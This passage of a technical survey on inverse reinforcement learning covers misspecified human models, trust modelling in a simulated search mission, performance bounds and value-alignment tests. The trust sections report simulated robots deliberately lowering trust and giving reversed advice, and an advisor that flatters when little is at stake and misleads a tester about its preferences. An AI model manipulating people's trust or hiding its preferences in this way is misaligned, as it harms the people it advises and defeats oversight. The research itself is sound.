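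Their first result is that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that, under one particular reward function, this person is unusually likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around the observed ones. Shrinking the intervals makes the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model's predictions arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward function, but the squared error in the inferred reward still exceeds half its maximum possible value.

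In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better if a parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers are better if it is near 1. The person picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, and the person has an odd attraction to that exact number. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to favor the exact actions in the data while almost identical actions remain unlikely. The proof also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, as in the search mission.

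Their second result is a guarantee for better-behaved models:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average divergence covers only the states the person visits and only the true reward function. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, once raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. This is plausible in many tasks, but Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a 3×3 grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

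Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The search mission satisfies the condition at p = 0.7 with κ = 1, but c is below 0.01 because people with very low weights on health almost never use the robot and their choices barely change with w. For the person who thinks threats are half as likely as reported, the bound on the squared error in w exceeds 100, although the largest possible squared error is 1 and the actual one is about 0.03.

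Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for people with mistaken beliefs about transition probabilities and for people who discount the future more than the model assumes. Both bounds on the KL divergence grow in proportion to the mistake, but the multipliers are large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the multiplier for mistaken transition probabilities is 75,000.

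The experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. The reward error rose with the model error, but small model errors never caused large reward errors. In three 8×4 grids, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a distant goal. The true reward was 3, a nearer and safer stopping place gave 1, and moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Simulated people who underestimated this risk headed for the goal too often, while those who discounted future rewards too heavily stopped early. The same pattern held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations.

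Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one, and the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the human policy's share increased. This is the most realistic of their tests, but the learner still had only one number to infer, and its model improved by moving directly towards the true policy. Researchers who improve a real model may fix one bias and leave another, and the experiment didn't test that case.

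### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate criticise the use of distances between reward parameters, because two reward functions can be close together but lead to different behaviour. For example, in the search mission, weights of 0.58 and 0.60 lead to different advice at p = 0.7, while 0.1 and 0.45 always lead to the same advice. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

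They ask instead whether the inferred reward has the right consequences. They assume that the agent knows the person's whole policy, considers every possible reward function and finds one that fits the policy exactly. If the agent uses the Boltzmann model, they prove the following:

- The inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, whatever the true reward is, if and only if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula.
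- The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if and only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, although κ can be wrong, and the true κ can even depend on the person's reward function.

An agent that assumes people are perfectly optimal has no comparable tolerance for error.

The agent can usually compensate for a wrong κ by rescaling the whole reward. It can't do this in the search mission, because the two weights must add up to 1. If it could infer the weights on health and time separately, the person with w = 0.9 and κ = 0.3 would appear to have weights of 0.27 and 0.03 under an assumed κ of 1. Their ratio would still be 9 to 1, so the advice would be right at every site. A restriction that makes the reward easier to identify can therefore make the inference more sensitive to a wrong κ.

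Skalse and Abate find no such tolerance for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. If the agent's value for either differs from the person's, the agent will infer the wrong best policy for some reward functions. This holds for the Boltzmann model and any other model whose predictions don't change under the potential shaping or redistribution described earlier.

Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and a reward in ten steps whose value an agent must infer. The later reward must be worth 28.7 to them, but an agent that assumes γ = 0.99 would infer 11.1. If the person then had to choose between 12 now and the same later reward in five steps, they would prefer to wait, since 28.7 × 0.9⁵ is 16.9. The agent would value waiting at only 10.5 and advise taking the 12.

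An agent can also be wrong about which options the person has. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, who found that this mistake is catastrophic in some cases. In the search mission, an agent that didn't know the armoured robot had broken down would take every unprotected search as evidence of a low w.

In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about transitions caused only limited error, but the learners had to infer just one reward value and knew the rest. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, so the inferred reward can be wrong in many more ways. Their theorems also prove only that some reward functions will cause problems, not that typical ones will. Their closest counterpart to the adversarial result is a proof that none of the standard models is robust to arbitrary small perturbations of a person's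 policy.

### People who don't discount exponentially

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times as much as one received now. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a factor of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. Going home instead has a reward of 0.

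With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

An agent that assumes exponential discounting can't explain buying a gym membership and then going home as two deliberate choices, because together they cost 1 and bring nothing. It must treat one of them as a slip. If it doesn't know how much the person values the purchase itself, it may conclude that they enjoy buying memberships.

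People who discount hyperbolically can still act differently from one another. A naïve person doesn't take the coming reversal into account, so they buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees it and never buys, while a resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each, which an agent can use in its likelihood, but they don't test which fits people best. They also prove that even with the right version, a person's choices usually don't reveal enough about the reward to determine what that person would do if they discounted exponentially. They leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work.

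### People who are still learning

A person's choices can also change because they are learning the task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who keep an estimate of each action's value in each state. The estimates start at zero and change after every attempt, and the person uses them to make Boltzmann choices. To infer the reward from such a person, the agent simulates one learner for each candidate reward function:

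1. It computes the policy that this learner would have after the attempts so far.
2. It multiplies the candidate's probability by the probability of the actions it observes in the next attempt.
3. It fills in the rewards the learner would have received in that attempt, and updates the learner's estimates.

In a 5×5 grid studied by Giles and Chan, each of 25 possible reward functions started with a probability of 4%. They found that an agent that wrongly treated a learner as having a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. The opposite error, treating a person with a fixed policy as a learner, was about as bad. When the agent ignored learning, its inferences were worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the person's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan point out that this supports the common approach of letting people practise before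 recording them.

The agent didn't need to know exactly how the person learned. The simulated learners had a parameter between 0 and 1 that set how much they relied on the rewards they later received rather than on their existing estimates. When the parameter's true value was 0.5, agents that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

A learner can even reveal more than an expert. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button. But if a learner gets an apple from one button and then presses it more often, they probably like apples. Giles and Chan also built an environment in which four reward functions related by potential shaping led to the same expert behaviour. The agent could not distinguish them by watching an expert, but when it watched a learner with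 κ = 5, its posterior converged on the true one. These results come from simulated people, and the agent knew in general how they learned. Giles and Chan leave open whether real people learn like this.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes weaker assumptions. In one version, the person is a no-regret learner, which means only that their average loss compared with always choosing the best action eventually falls to zero. An observer can then learn the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this guess loses at most 1 more in total than the person does.

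But the observer cannot in general learn how much the person values the other actions, which is also true when the person is perfectly rational. So the total error in the inferred rewards can grow in proportion to the number of choices.

The other version assumes that the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards over time. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of these frequencies. If the person's total error over T choices grows in proportion to √T, the main terms in the observer's total error grow only slightly faster, so its average error approaches zero.

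This guarantee is of little use for short interactions. After 40 repeated choices between two actions, with κ = 1, 95% confidence and the rarer action chosen a tenth of the time, the bound on the observer's error is about 13, even without the part due to the person's own learning, while the costs in the simulated search mission are only 10. The observer must also know κ.

### Inferring κ along with the reward

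An agent can treat κ as another unknown instead of fixing it, as Kleine Büning and colleagues do. In the search mission, the agent would keep a probability for each pair of w and κ, and update these probabilities after every choice. If no weight explains the person's behaviour well, probability shifts towards low values of κ. The agent's predictions then become less definite, and its estimate of w stays uncertain.

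Suppose a person decides alone at 10 sites with p = 0.9 and 10 with p = 0.1, and uses the robot at five of each. Something other than the threat probability is driving their choices. An agent with κ fixed at 1 finds a best-fitting weight of 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.04. It predicts that the person will use the robot at only 3% of the sites with p = 0.1, although they used it at half of them. With κ = 0.1, the best-fitting weight is 0.62, but the standard error is about 0.29 and the prediction is 42%. The person's choices are more than 200,000 times as likely under this fit as under the best fit with κ = 1, so an agent that infers κ would remain very uncertain about this person's w.

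The extra computation is small here, since 101 values of w and 20 of κ give the agent 2,020 probabilities to update. The agent needs choices at different threat probabilities, because it can't separate κ from w at just one. A low κ also doesn't show why the model fits badly. The person may be careless, or they may be paying close attention to something that the reward function leaves out.

This method also misses some systematic mistakes. The person with w = 0.8 and κ = 1 who thinks threats are half as likely as the drone reports would choose exactly like someone with w = 0.67 and κ = 0.6 who believes the drone.

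### Inferring mistaken beliefs

To detect this mistake, the agent has to consider that the person's beliefs may differ from its own. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer an expert's reward function together with the transition probabilities the expert believes in. For each combination, they compute the policy of someone with that reward and those beliefs, and compare it with the recorded actions. The objective is the average over the recorded steps of

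log P(action | reward, beliefs) + λ log P(next state | beliefs)

The first term favours combinations that explain the expert's actions, and the second favours beliefs that predict what really happened. λ sets how accurate the agent expects the expert's beliefs to be. Without the second term, the agent couldn't tell whether the expert chose an action because they value its results or because they overestimate the chance of getting them. Wei and colleagues say their prior only partly reduces this ambiguity.

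In the search mission, the agent could add a factor b by which the person scales the reported threat probability. The log-odds of using the robot when they decide alone become

log-odds = 10κ[wbp − (1 − w)]

This is a straight line in p, so the choices determine only its slope and intercept, which are not enough to identify w, b and κ together. If the agent knows that κ is 1, the intercept gives w and the slope then gives b, so it would correctly find w = 0.8 and b = 0.5 for the person in the example. If it doesn't know κ, it must rely on its prior or ask the person how likely they think a threat is.

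Inferring the expert's reward and beliefs together takes much more computation in larger problems, because every change to either one changes the expert's best policy. Wei and colleagues make the computation manageable by updating the policy gradually and looking for the single most probable combination of reward and beliefs instead of the full posterior. They report better results than earlier methods in simulated robot control. These results are about how well the learned policy performs, especially when the agent assumes that the expert's beliefs are accurate, so they are weak evidence that the method can recover a person's mistaken beliefs.

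### Discounting old evidence

If the person is learning or their preferences are changing, the agent can give less weight to older choices. A simple way is to raise the old distribution to a power ρ slightly below 1 before each update:

bᵢ₊₁(w) ∝ P(choice at site i | w) × bᵢ(w)^ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a choice loses 10% of its remaining influence (measured on a logarithmic scale) at each later site. In the earlier example of a person whose weight changes after five rejections, those rejections favoured w = 0.3 over 0.9 by a factor of about 300 billion. With ρ = 0.9, the factor falls to about 14 after another 20 sites.

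Discounting older choices takes almost no extra computation and requires no theory of how the person changes, but the agent never becomes more certain than about ten recent choices would justify. For someone with w = 0.7 who decides alone at sites with p = 0.7, its uncertainty about w would level off at about 0.06, compared with 0.03 after 40 fully weighted choices. The formula also gradually erases an informed prior, unless the agent stores the prior separately and discounts only the evidence from the person's choices.

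Discounting older choices also discards the information in how a learner's behaviour changes. In some of Giles and Chan's simulations, the early attempts were the most informative, provided the agent modelled the learning. Discounting also doesn't help with a bias that never changes. Someone who always thinks threats are half as likely as reported makes the same mistake in recent choices as in old ones.

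## Using the inferred reward to estimate performance

In the search mission, the non-adaptive learner uses the inferred w only for performance estimation. After each site it goes through five steps:

1. It updates its distribution over w and takes the mean as its estimate.
2. It scores its last recommendation as a success or a failure for a person with that w.
3. It raises its estimate of the person's trust after a success and lowers it after a failure.
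4. It predicts how likely the person is to follow each possible recommendation at the next site.
5. It makes the recommendation with the best expected result by its own weights, including the effect on later sites.

### Scoring the last recommendation

Bhat and colleagues count a recommendation as a success if the recommended action would have given the person at least as much reward as the other action. The agent can make this comparison once the search has revealed whether there was a threat. Success doesn't depend on whether the person followed the advice, so someone who refuses the armoured robot and gets hurt may trust the agent more afterwards.

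With the costs from the simulation, the scores are:

| Advice | Threat inside? | Cost of following it | Cost of the other action | Success if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the robot | Yes | 10(1 − w) | 10w | w is 0.5 or more |
| Use the robot | No | 10(1 − w) | 0 | w is 1 |
| Go in without it | Yes | 10w | 10(1 − w) | w is 0.5 or less |
| Go in without it | No | 0 | 10(1 − w) | Always |

Unless the person gives time no weight at all, the score changes only at w = 0.5, and only if there was a threat. The agent therefore needs a much less precise estimate of w to score its advice than to choose advice that suits the person, because that choice depends on thresholds that can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

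Guo and colleagues used a simpler rule in their simulation, in which advice succeeds if it matches the presence of a threat. This rule always agrees with the reward-based rule for people with w between 0.5 and 1. The two can disagree when w is below 0.5, because the reward-based rule then always counts advice to use the robot as a failure and advice to go in without it as a success. Bhat and colleagues expect most people to care more about health, so in this task the inferred w would change the score for only a minority of people.

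However, a non-learner can also misjudge people in the majority if its own weights are unusual. Suppose its w is 0.5, so it recommends going in unprotected unless a threat is certain. This advice can never fail by the non-learner's weights, because they treat an injury and a deployment as equally bad. But a person with w = 0.7 counts the advice as a failure every time there is a threat.

The rule scores advice by its outcome, which the agent doesn't know when it chooses the advice. At a site with a threat probability of 0.2, the armoured robot is the better choice for a person with w = 0.9, but four times out of five the site is empty and the advice counts as a failure. In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, trust was generally very low when the person and the agent both gave overwhelming weight to health, even though their values matched. A person who judged advice by whether it was sensible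 at the time would not lose trust in this way.

Scoring is also harder with more than two actions. Bhat and colleagues point out that a person may then be satisfied with advice that is good enough, so the agent can't just compare the recommended action with one alternative.

### How trust responds to successes and failures

Bhat and colleagues represent trust with a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1 that has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is

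t = α / (α + β)

A success adds vˢ to α, and a failure adds vᶠ to β. These increments and the starting values of α and β differ between people, so the agent estimates all four by maximum likelihood from the person's trust ratings.

Guo and colleagues set the increments to 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, because a failure affects trust more than a success does. If α is 60 and β is 40, trust is 0.60. A success raises it to 0.64 and a failure lowers it to 0.50. With these increments, the agent has to succeed three times out of four to keep trust at 0.60. Trust also becomes more stable with experience. If α were 600 and β were 400, the same failure would lower trust only to 0.59.

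A wrong score therefore leads to a wrong estimate of trust. Suppose the non-learner has w = 0.5, the person has w = 0.7, and 23 of 40 sites contain a threat, as in the missions that people played. If trust starts at 0.60 and the agent always recommends going in unprotected, the non-learner records 40 successes and estimates the person's final trust at 0.92. The correct scores are 17 successes and 23 failures, which bring trust down to 0.32. The person's ratings would contradict the non-learner's estimate, but its model couldn't account for the drop in trust because the non-learner has recorded no failures.

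The agent may not know whether the person's w is above or below 0.5, but using the posterior mean forces it to pick one. Suppose it assigns 55% probability to weights below 0.5 and 45% to weights above, with a mean of 0.48, and its advice to use the robot has just led to a threat. Using the mean, it would record a failure and lower trust from 0.60 to 0.50. Averaging over the two possibilities would give 0.56, which better reflects what the agent knows.

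### Planning around the person's reaction

The agent plans by value iteration, starting from the last site and working backwards. At the last site it picks the recommendation with the highest expected reward by its own weights. At each earlier site it also counts the discounted value of the trust it expects to have afterwards:

Q(trust, advice) = E[agent's reward at this site] + γ E[V(trust at the next site)]

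Both expectations depend on the person's w, which affects what they do at this site and whether they count the advice as a success. The order of successes and failures doesn't affect trust, so the calculation for a mission of 40 sites covers only 820 combinations of site and trust level.

The agent's influence depends on the person's trust, t. Recommending an action rather than its opposite raises the probability that the person takes it by exactly t. At the last site, the agent therefore always recommends the action whose outcome best serves its objective. At earlier sites, it may do better to recommend something else to gain influence for later.

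For example, suppose the agent's w is 0.7, the person's is 0.3, and two sites remain, with threat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Trust is 0.60, with α = 60 and β = 40 as before. By the agent's weights, using the robot gives a reward of −3 at either site. Going in without it gives an average reward of −3.5 at the first site and −6.3 at the second. Using the robot is therefore better at both sites by the agent's weights, by 0.5 at the first and 3.3 at the second.

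Recommending the robot at the first site would gain the agent 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) but would count as a failure for this person and lower trust to 0.50. Recommending against it would raise trust to 0.64. The higher trust would gain the agent an extra 0.44 at the second site, or 0.40 after discounting with γ = 0.9. A non-adaptive learner that has inferred the person's w therefore recommends going in unprotected at the first site and using the robot at the second. The non-learner assumes that the person's w is 0.7 and expects either recommendation to succeed half the time at the first site. It therefore predicts that its choice won't affect trust, and recommends the robot at both sites.

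The non-adaptive learner gets a better result by its own standards because it predicts the person's reaction correctly. The person also benefits in this case. By their own weights, their expected loss over the two sites is about 7.0, compared with 9.7 if the non-learner advises them. But this benefit is a side effect, because the agent advises against the robot only to make the person more likely to accept it at the second site, where they lose 7 by using it and would lose 2.7 on average by going in without it.

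### Trust manipulation

In Guo and colleagues' simulation of their reverse psychology model, a robot that plans around trust can steer someone with trust of 0.2 as easily as someone with trust of 0.8, because people who don't follow its advice do the opposite. The robot has little influence only when trust is near 0.5.

The simulated robot therefore tried to move trust away from 0.5, sometimes by deliberately lowering it. When trust was already low, the robot had an incentive to lower it further. Even at exactly 0.5, the robot preferred to lower trust, because failures change trust faster than successes do.

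Guo and colleagues averaged the results of 15-site missions over 10,000 runs. When trust started at 0.33 and the robot detected threats accurately, trust fell to 0.22 and the team's average reward was −768, slightly better than the −798 it earned when trust started at 0.67. The robot's reward function contained no term for trust, so lowering trust carried no direct penalty.

To discourage the robot from giving reversed advice, the researchers gave it an extra reward whenever its advice increased trust, with the largest bonuses early in the mission. When trust started high, the team's average reward barely changed, from −798 to −801. When trust started low, the average reward fell from −768 to −833, and final trust rose only from 0.22 to 0.35. When the mission had only one site left, the robot still gave reversed advice to people with low trust.

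Manipulation also backfires if people don't behave as the robot expects. In simulations where people ignored advice they didn't trust and used their own judgement, a robot that expected them to do the opposite of that advice earned a reward of −809 when trust started low, compared with −711 for a robot with the right model.

Bhat and colleagues expect no such manipulation under their own model of human choice, as long as the person and the robot have the same values. In this model, more trust helps the robot only when the person would otherwise have chosen something the robot doesn't want. If the two have the same weights and κ is 1, the person usually makes the robot's preferred choice anyway, and chooses differently mainly when the options are almost equally good. A short calculation shows that having complete trust instead of none is then worth at most 0.28 to the robot at any one site,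 compared with about 3.3 at the second site in the example with different weights.

The non-adaptive learner doesn't have to meet the condition, because it keeps its own weights whatever it learns about the person. It would not deliberately lower trust, as the robot in Guo's simulation did, because distrust does not help it when people simply ignore advice. But it has an incentive to say what the person wants to hear when little is at stake, and to use the resulting trust when more is. A better estimate of w makes it better at this. Bhat and colleagues' experiments did not test for this behaviour.

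### Keeping the task's reward and modelling the user

An agent may need a model of the person even when everyone agrees on the objective. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that keeps the task's reward function and infers how the user responds to suggestions. The user accepts a suggestion with some probability and otherwise follows their own policy, which need not be rational.

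A small example shows that the best policy for a task can be bad advice. The user first chooses left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where left gives −1 and right gives +1. The best policy is to go right twice, for a reward of 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the start and gets 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would pick at random.

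Suppose the assistant recommends right both times and the user accepts each suggestion with probability a:

1. With probability 1 − a, the user ignores the first suggestion, goes left and gets 0.5.
2. With probability a, they reach the second choice. They then go right with probability a + (1 − a)/2 and left with probability (1 − a)/2, which gives an expected reward of a.
3. The total expected reward is (1 − a)/2 + a².

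This is less than 0.5 whenever a is between 0 and 0.5. At a = 0.25, for example, it is 0.44. The assistant persuades the user to take the risky route but can't reliably help them finish it. When a is below 0.5, the assistant should recommend left, which gives the user 0.5 for certain. When a = 0.8, recommending right gives 0.74.

Dieckow and Murena find the best advice in general by building the user's response into the transition probabilities of a new MDP. The assistant's action in this MDP is a suggestion, and its effect is a mixture of what happens if the user accepts it and what happens if they follow their own policy. If the assistant knows the user's policy and acceptance probability, the optimal policy of this MDP never does worse than leaving the user alone. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) had proposed a closely related MDP and identified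 classes of problems where an adviser can ignore imperfect acceptance at some states. It didn't cover how to infer the user's parameters.

Dieckow and Murena infer them with Bayes' rule. Their likelihood has the same form as the one for advice in the search mission, but uses the acceptance probability in place of trust. At each step, the assistant draws several possible users from its posterior, finds the best suggestion for each, and picks one of these suggestions at random.

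The assistant was tested in a grid world where simulated users had to reach a target but were attracted or repelled by landmarks on the way. Across 20 random sets of preferences, an assistant that knew the user's behaviour earned higher and less variable rewards than one that recommended the best policy for the task, particularly when users rarely accepted advice. In an environment with strongly repellent areas, an assistant that had to infer the user's behaviour did as well as one that knew it, as long as users accepted at most 30% of suggestions. When acceptance fell over time and the assistant could choose not to make a suggestion, it saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

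The assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its recommendations. In the two-step example, however, underestimating a can lead to a larger loss than overestimating it. Recommending left to a user with a = 0.8, an underestimate, loses 0.24 compared with the best advice, while recommending right to a user with a = 0.25, an overestimate, loses 0.06. But only the overestimate leaves the user worse off than they would be without help.

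All the users were simulated, and the results measure only the task's reward. If a person avoids a landmark because they dislike being near it, an assistant that steers them past it gets full credit for reaching the target and no penalty for the discomfort. This scoring is reasonable if the aversion is a mistake, but not if it reflects something the person values.

### Bounding the loss over the posterior

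The methods above evaluate advice with a single estimate of the reward or average over a few samples. If a policy could cause serious harm, the agent also needs to know how badly the policy might do under other rewards that fit the person's choices. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed by watching demonstrations. Brown and Niekum want a bound on how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best one before anyone uses it.

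For a policy π and a reward function R, the loss is

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

where V*(R) is the value of the best policy under R, and V^π(R) is the value of π. Brown and Niekum draw many reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk, calculate the loss under each, and sort the results. The 95th percentile of these losses is called the value at risk. According to the posterior, there is at most a 5% chance that the true loss is larger.

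Because the samples are random, Brown and Niekum move slightly further up the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is the 950th smallest loss, but they would use the 961st to be 95% confident that it is at least as large as the true percentile. This calculation assumes independent samples, so the real confidence is lower when successive samples resemble each other. Brown and Niekum also require the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1, because otherwise multiplying the reward could make the loss arbitrarily large.

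In the worked example with four possible weights, suppose the person has just rejected advice to use the armoured robot at a site with a threat probability of 0.7. The table shows the loss per site for two policies at further sites of the same kind.

| w | Posterior probability | Loss from never using the robot | Loss from always using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.5 |
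| 0.7 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 5.3 | 0 |

Never using the robot has an expected loss of only about 0.14 per site, but its 95th-percentile loss is 1.9 because there is still a 7% chance that the person would be clearly better off with the robot. Always using it has an expected loss of 3.1 and a 95th-percentile loss of 4.9. If the designers allowed a 95th-percentile loss of at most 1, the agent would need more evidence before choosing never to use the robot. A second rejection of the same advice would be enough, since it would lower that policy's 95th-percentile loss to zero.

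In a fixed environment, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states do not affect these bounds, because neither changes the difference in value between two policies. Redistribution can still change the score of a single recommendation, as it did for the anxious person described earlier.

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9×9 grids. With one demonstration, the average bound was 0.94 above the true loss, and it was a valid upper bound 98% of the time. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight.

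They also ranked three driving policies after one 100-step demonstration of safe driving. For comparison, they calculated a worst-case bound from how often each policy and the demonstration visit each kind of state, assuming the least favourable reward weights.

| Policy | Average collisions | 95th-percentile bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
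| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The 95th-percentile bound ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy as the most dangerous because that policy used the lanes differently from the demonstrator. This bound did not account for the evidence that the demonstrator cared about collisions and not about lanes.

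However, the bounds depend on the model of human choice. When simulated demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, Brown and Niekum got reliable bounds with values of κ above 1 and up to 10, but with κ = 50 the bound was often below the true loss. In the search mission, assuming κ = 0.3 instead of 1 would have given an expected loss of 0.81 from never using the robot and a 95th-percentile loss of 5.3. If 0.3 were the correct value, an agent that assumed κ = 1 would report a 95th-percentile loss of 1.9 and could not tell from the calculation that this was too low.

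An agent can also use the bound to guide its learning. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent chooses questions that should reduce its policy's value at risk. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent uses value-at-risk bounds to judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations.

### Performance bounds without planning

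Like PolicyWalk, Brown and Niekum's method has to plan for every sampled reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by learning from comparisons between demonstrations. The likelihood applies the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories, so the agent only has to add up the reward along each one. The reward is a weighted sum of 64 features that a neural network learned from the demonstrations.

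The same structure lets the agent evaluate a policy with little computation. The agent runs the policy to find how much of each feature the policy collects, then multiplies these totals by each sampled set of weights. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor to draw one.

In tests of the method on Atari games, the agent could not see the score. Some of the policies evaluated did nothing. The predicted returns below are on the scale of the learned reward, so they aren't directly comparable with the game scores.

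| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In both games, better players survive longer, so the agent learned to associate long games with high reward. A policy that did nothing for as long as possible therefore had a higher mean return under the inferred reward than a competent player. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile of its return revealed the problem, because some plausible reward functions gave the policy an extremely low return.

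A poor 5th percentile doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy. In Breakout, the policy with the highest true score had by far the worst bound, probably because it reached parts of the game that none of the demonstrations covered. Brown and colleagues then added one run of this policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one run of the do-nothing policy, ranked below them all. The 5th percentile changed to 289.1 for the highest-scoring policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy. The bound is therefore useful for deciding which behaviour to ask a person about, even when it doesn't establish whether that behaviour is good.

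### Testing whether an agent's values match the person's

A person may also want to check an agent that already has its own reward function, such as a non-adaptive learner. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short "driver's test" for this purpose. The paper defines an agent as ε-value aligned if, in every state, its policy's value under the person's reward is within ε of the best achievable. When ε = 0, the agent has to act optimally under that reward.

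The person can test the agent without finding its exact reward function. Suppose the person's w is 0.7 and the possible threat probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Any agent with w between the nearest dividing lines, 0.67 and 0.77, will agree with the person at every site. The person therefore only has to ask what the agent prefers at p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. If it would go in unprotected at 0.3 and use the robot at 0.5, its preferences at the other three probabilities follow.

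In the general version, each pair of a best action and a worse one likewise gives a condition that the agent's reward weights must satisfy, and the tester keeps only the conditions that the others don't already imply. Brown and colleagues prove that passing the test guarantees exact alignment if the agent is rational and both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester can ask the agent for its weights, for rewards or values, or for preferences between trajectories. Watching the agent's actions gives no such guarantee, since an agent that chose the right action once might choose a different one next time.

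People usually can't write down their own reward weights, so the tester first has to infer them. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues collected a simulated person's preferences between trajectories and built tests from the pairs with a large enough difference in estimated value. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used six questions. A pilot study with preferences from real people produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

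A tester who relies on an agent's advice can also be misled if the agent plans around trust. In the earlier two-site example, the non-adaptive learner had w = 0.7 but recommended going in unprotected at p = 0.5, because this would make the person trust it more. A tester who assumed that the recommendation reflected the learner's preferences would conclude that its w was below 0.67. The tester therefore needs questions that reveal what the agent prefers, because its recommendations during a mission may not.

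## Using the inferred reward as the agent's own objective

Bhat and colleagues' adaptive learner follows the same five steps as the non-adaptive learner, but in the last step it plans with the latest estimate of the person's reward weight instead of its own weight.

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, κ is 1 and trust is 0.6. The first estimate is 0.5, so at a site with a threat probability of 0.7 the agent recommends going in without the armoured robot. The estimate falls to 0.44 if the person follows the recommendation and rises to 0.78 if they use the robot anyway. After that rise, leaving aside effects on trust, the agent would recommend the robot at any site with a threat probability above 0.28.

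Adopting the person's inferred reward removes the conflict that led the non-adaptive learner to give advice for the sake of later influence. In the earlier two-site example, the person had w = 0.3 and the agent had w = 0.7. An adaptive learner that had inferred the 0.3 would recommend going in unprotected at both sites. The person's expected loss, measured by their own weights, would be about 4.2, compared with 7.0 under the non-adaptive learner and 9.7 under the non-learner.

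The planner treats the latest estimate as the true weight for the rest of the mission. It predicts how advice will change trust, but not how the person's next choice will change the estimate.

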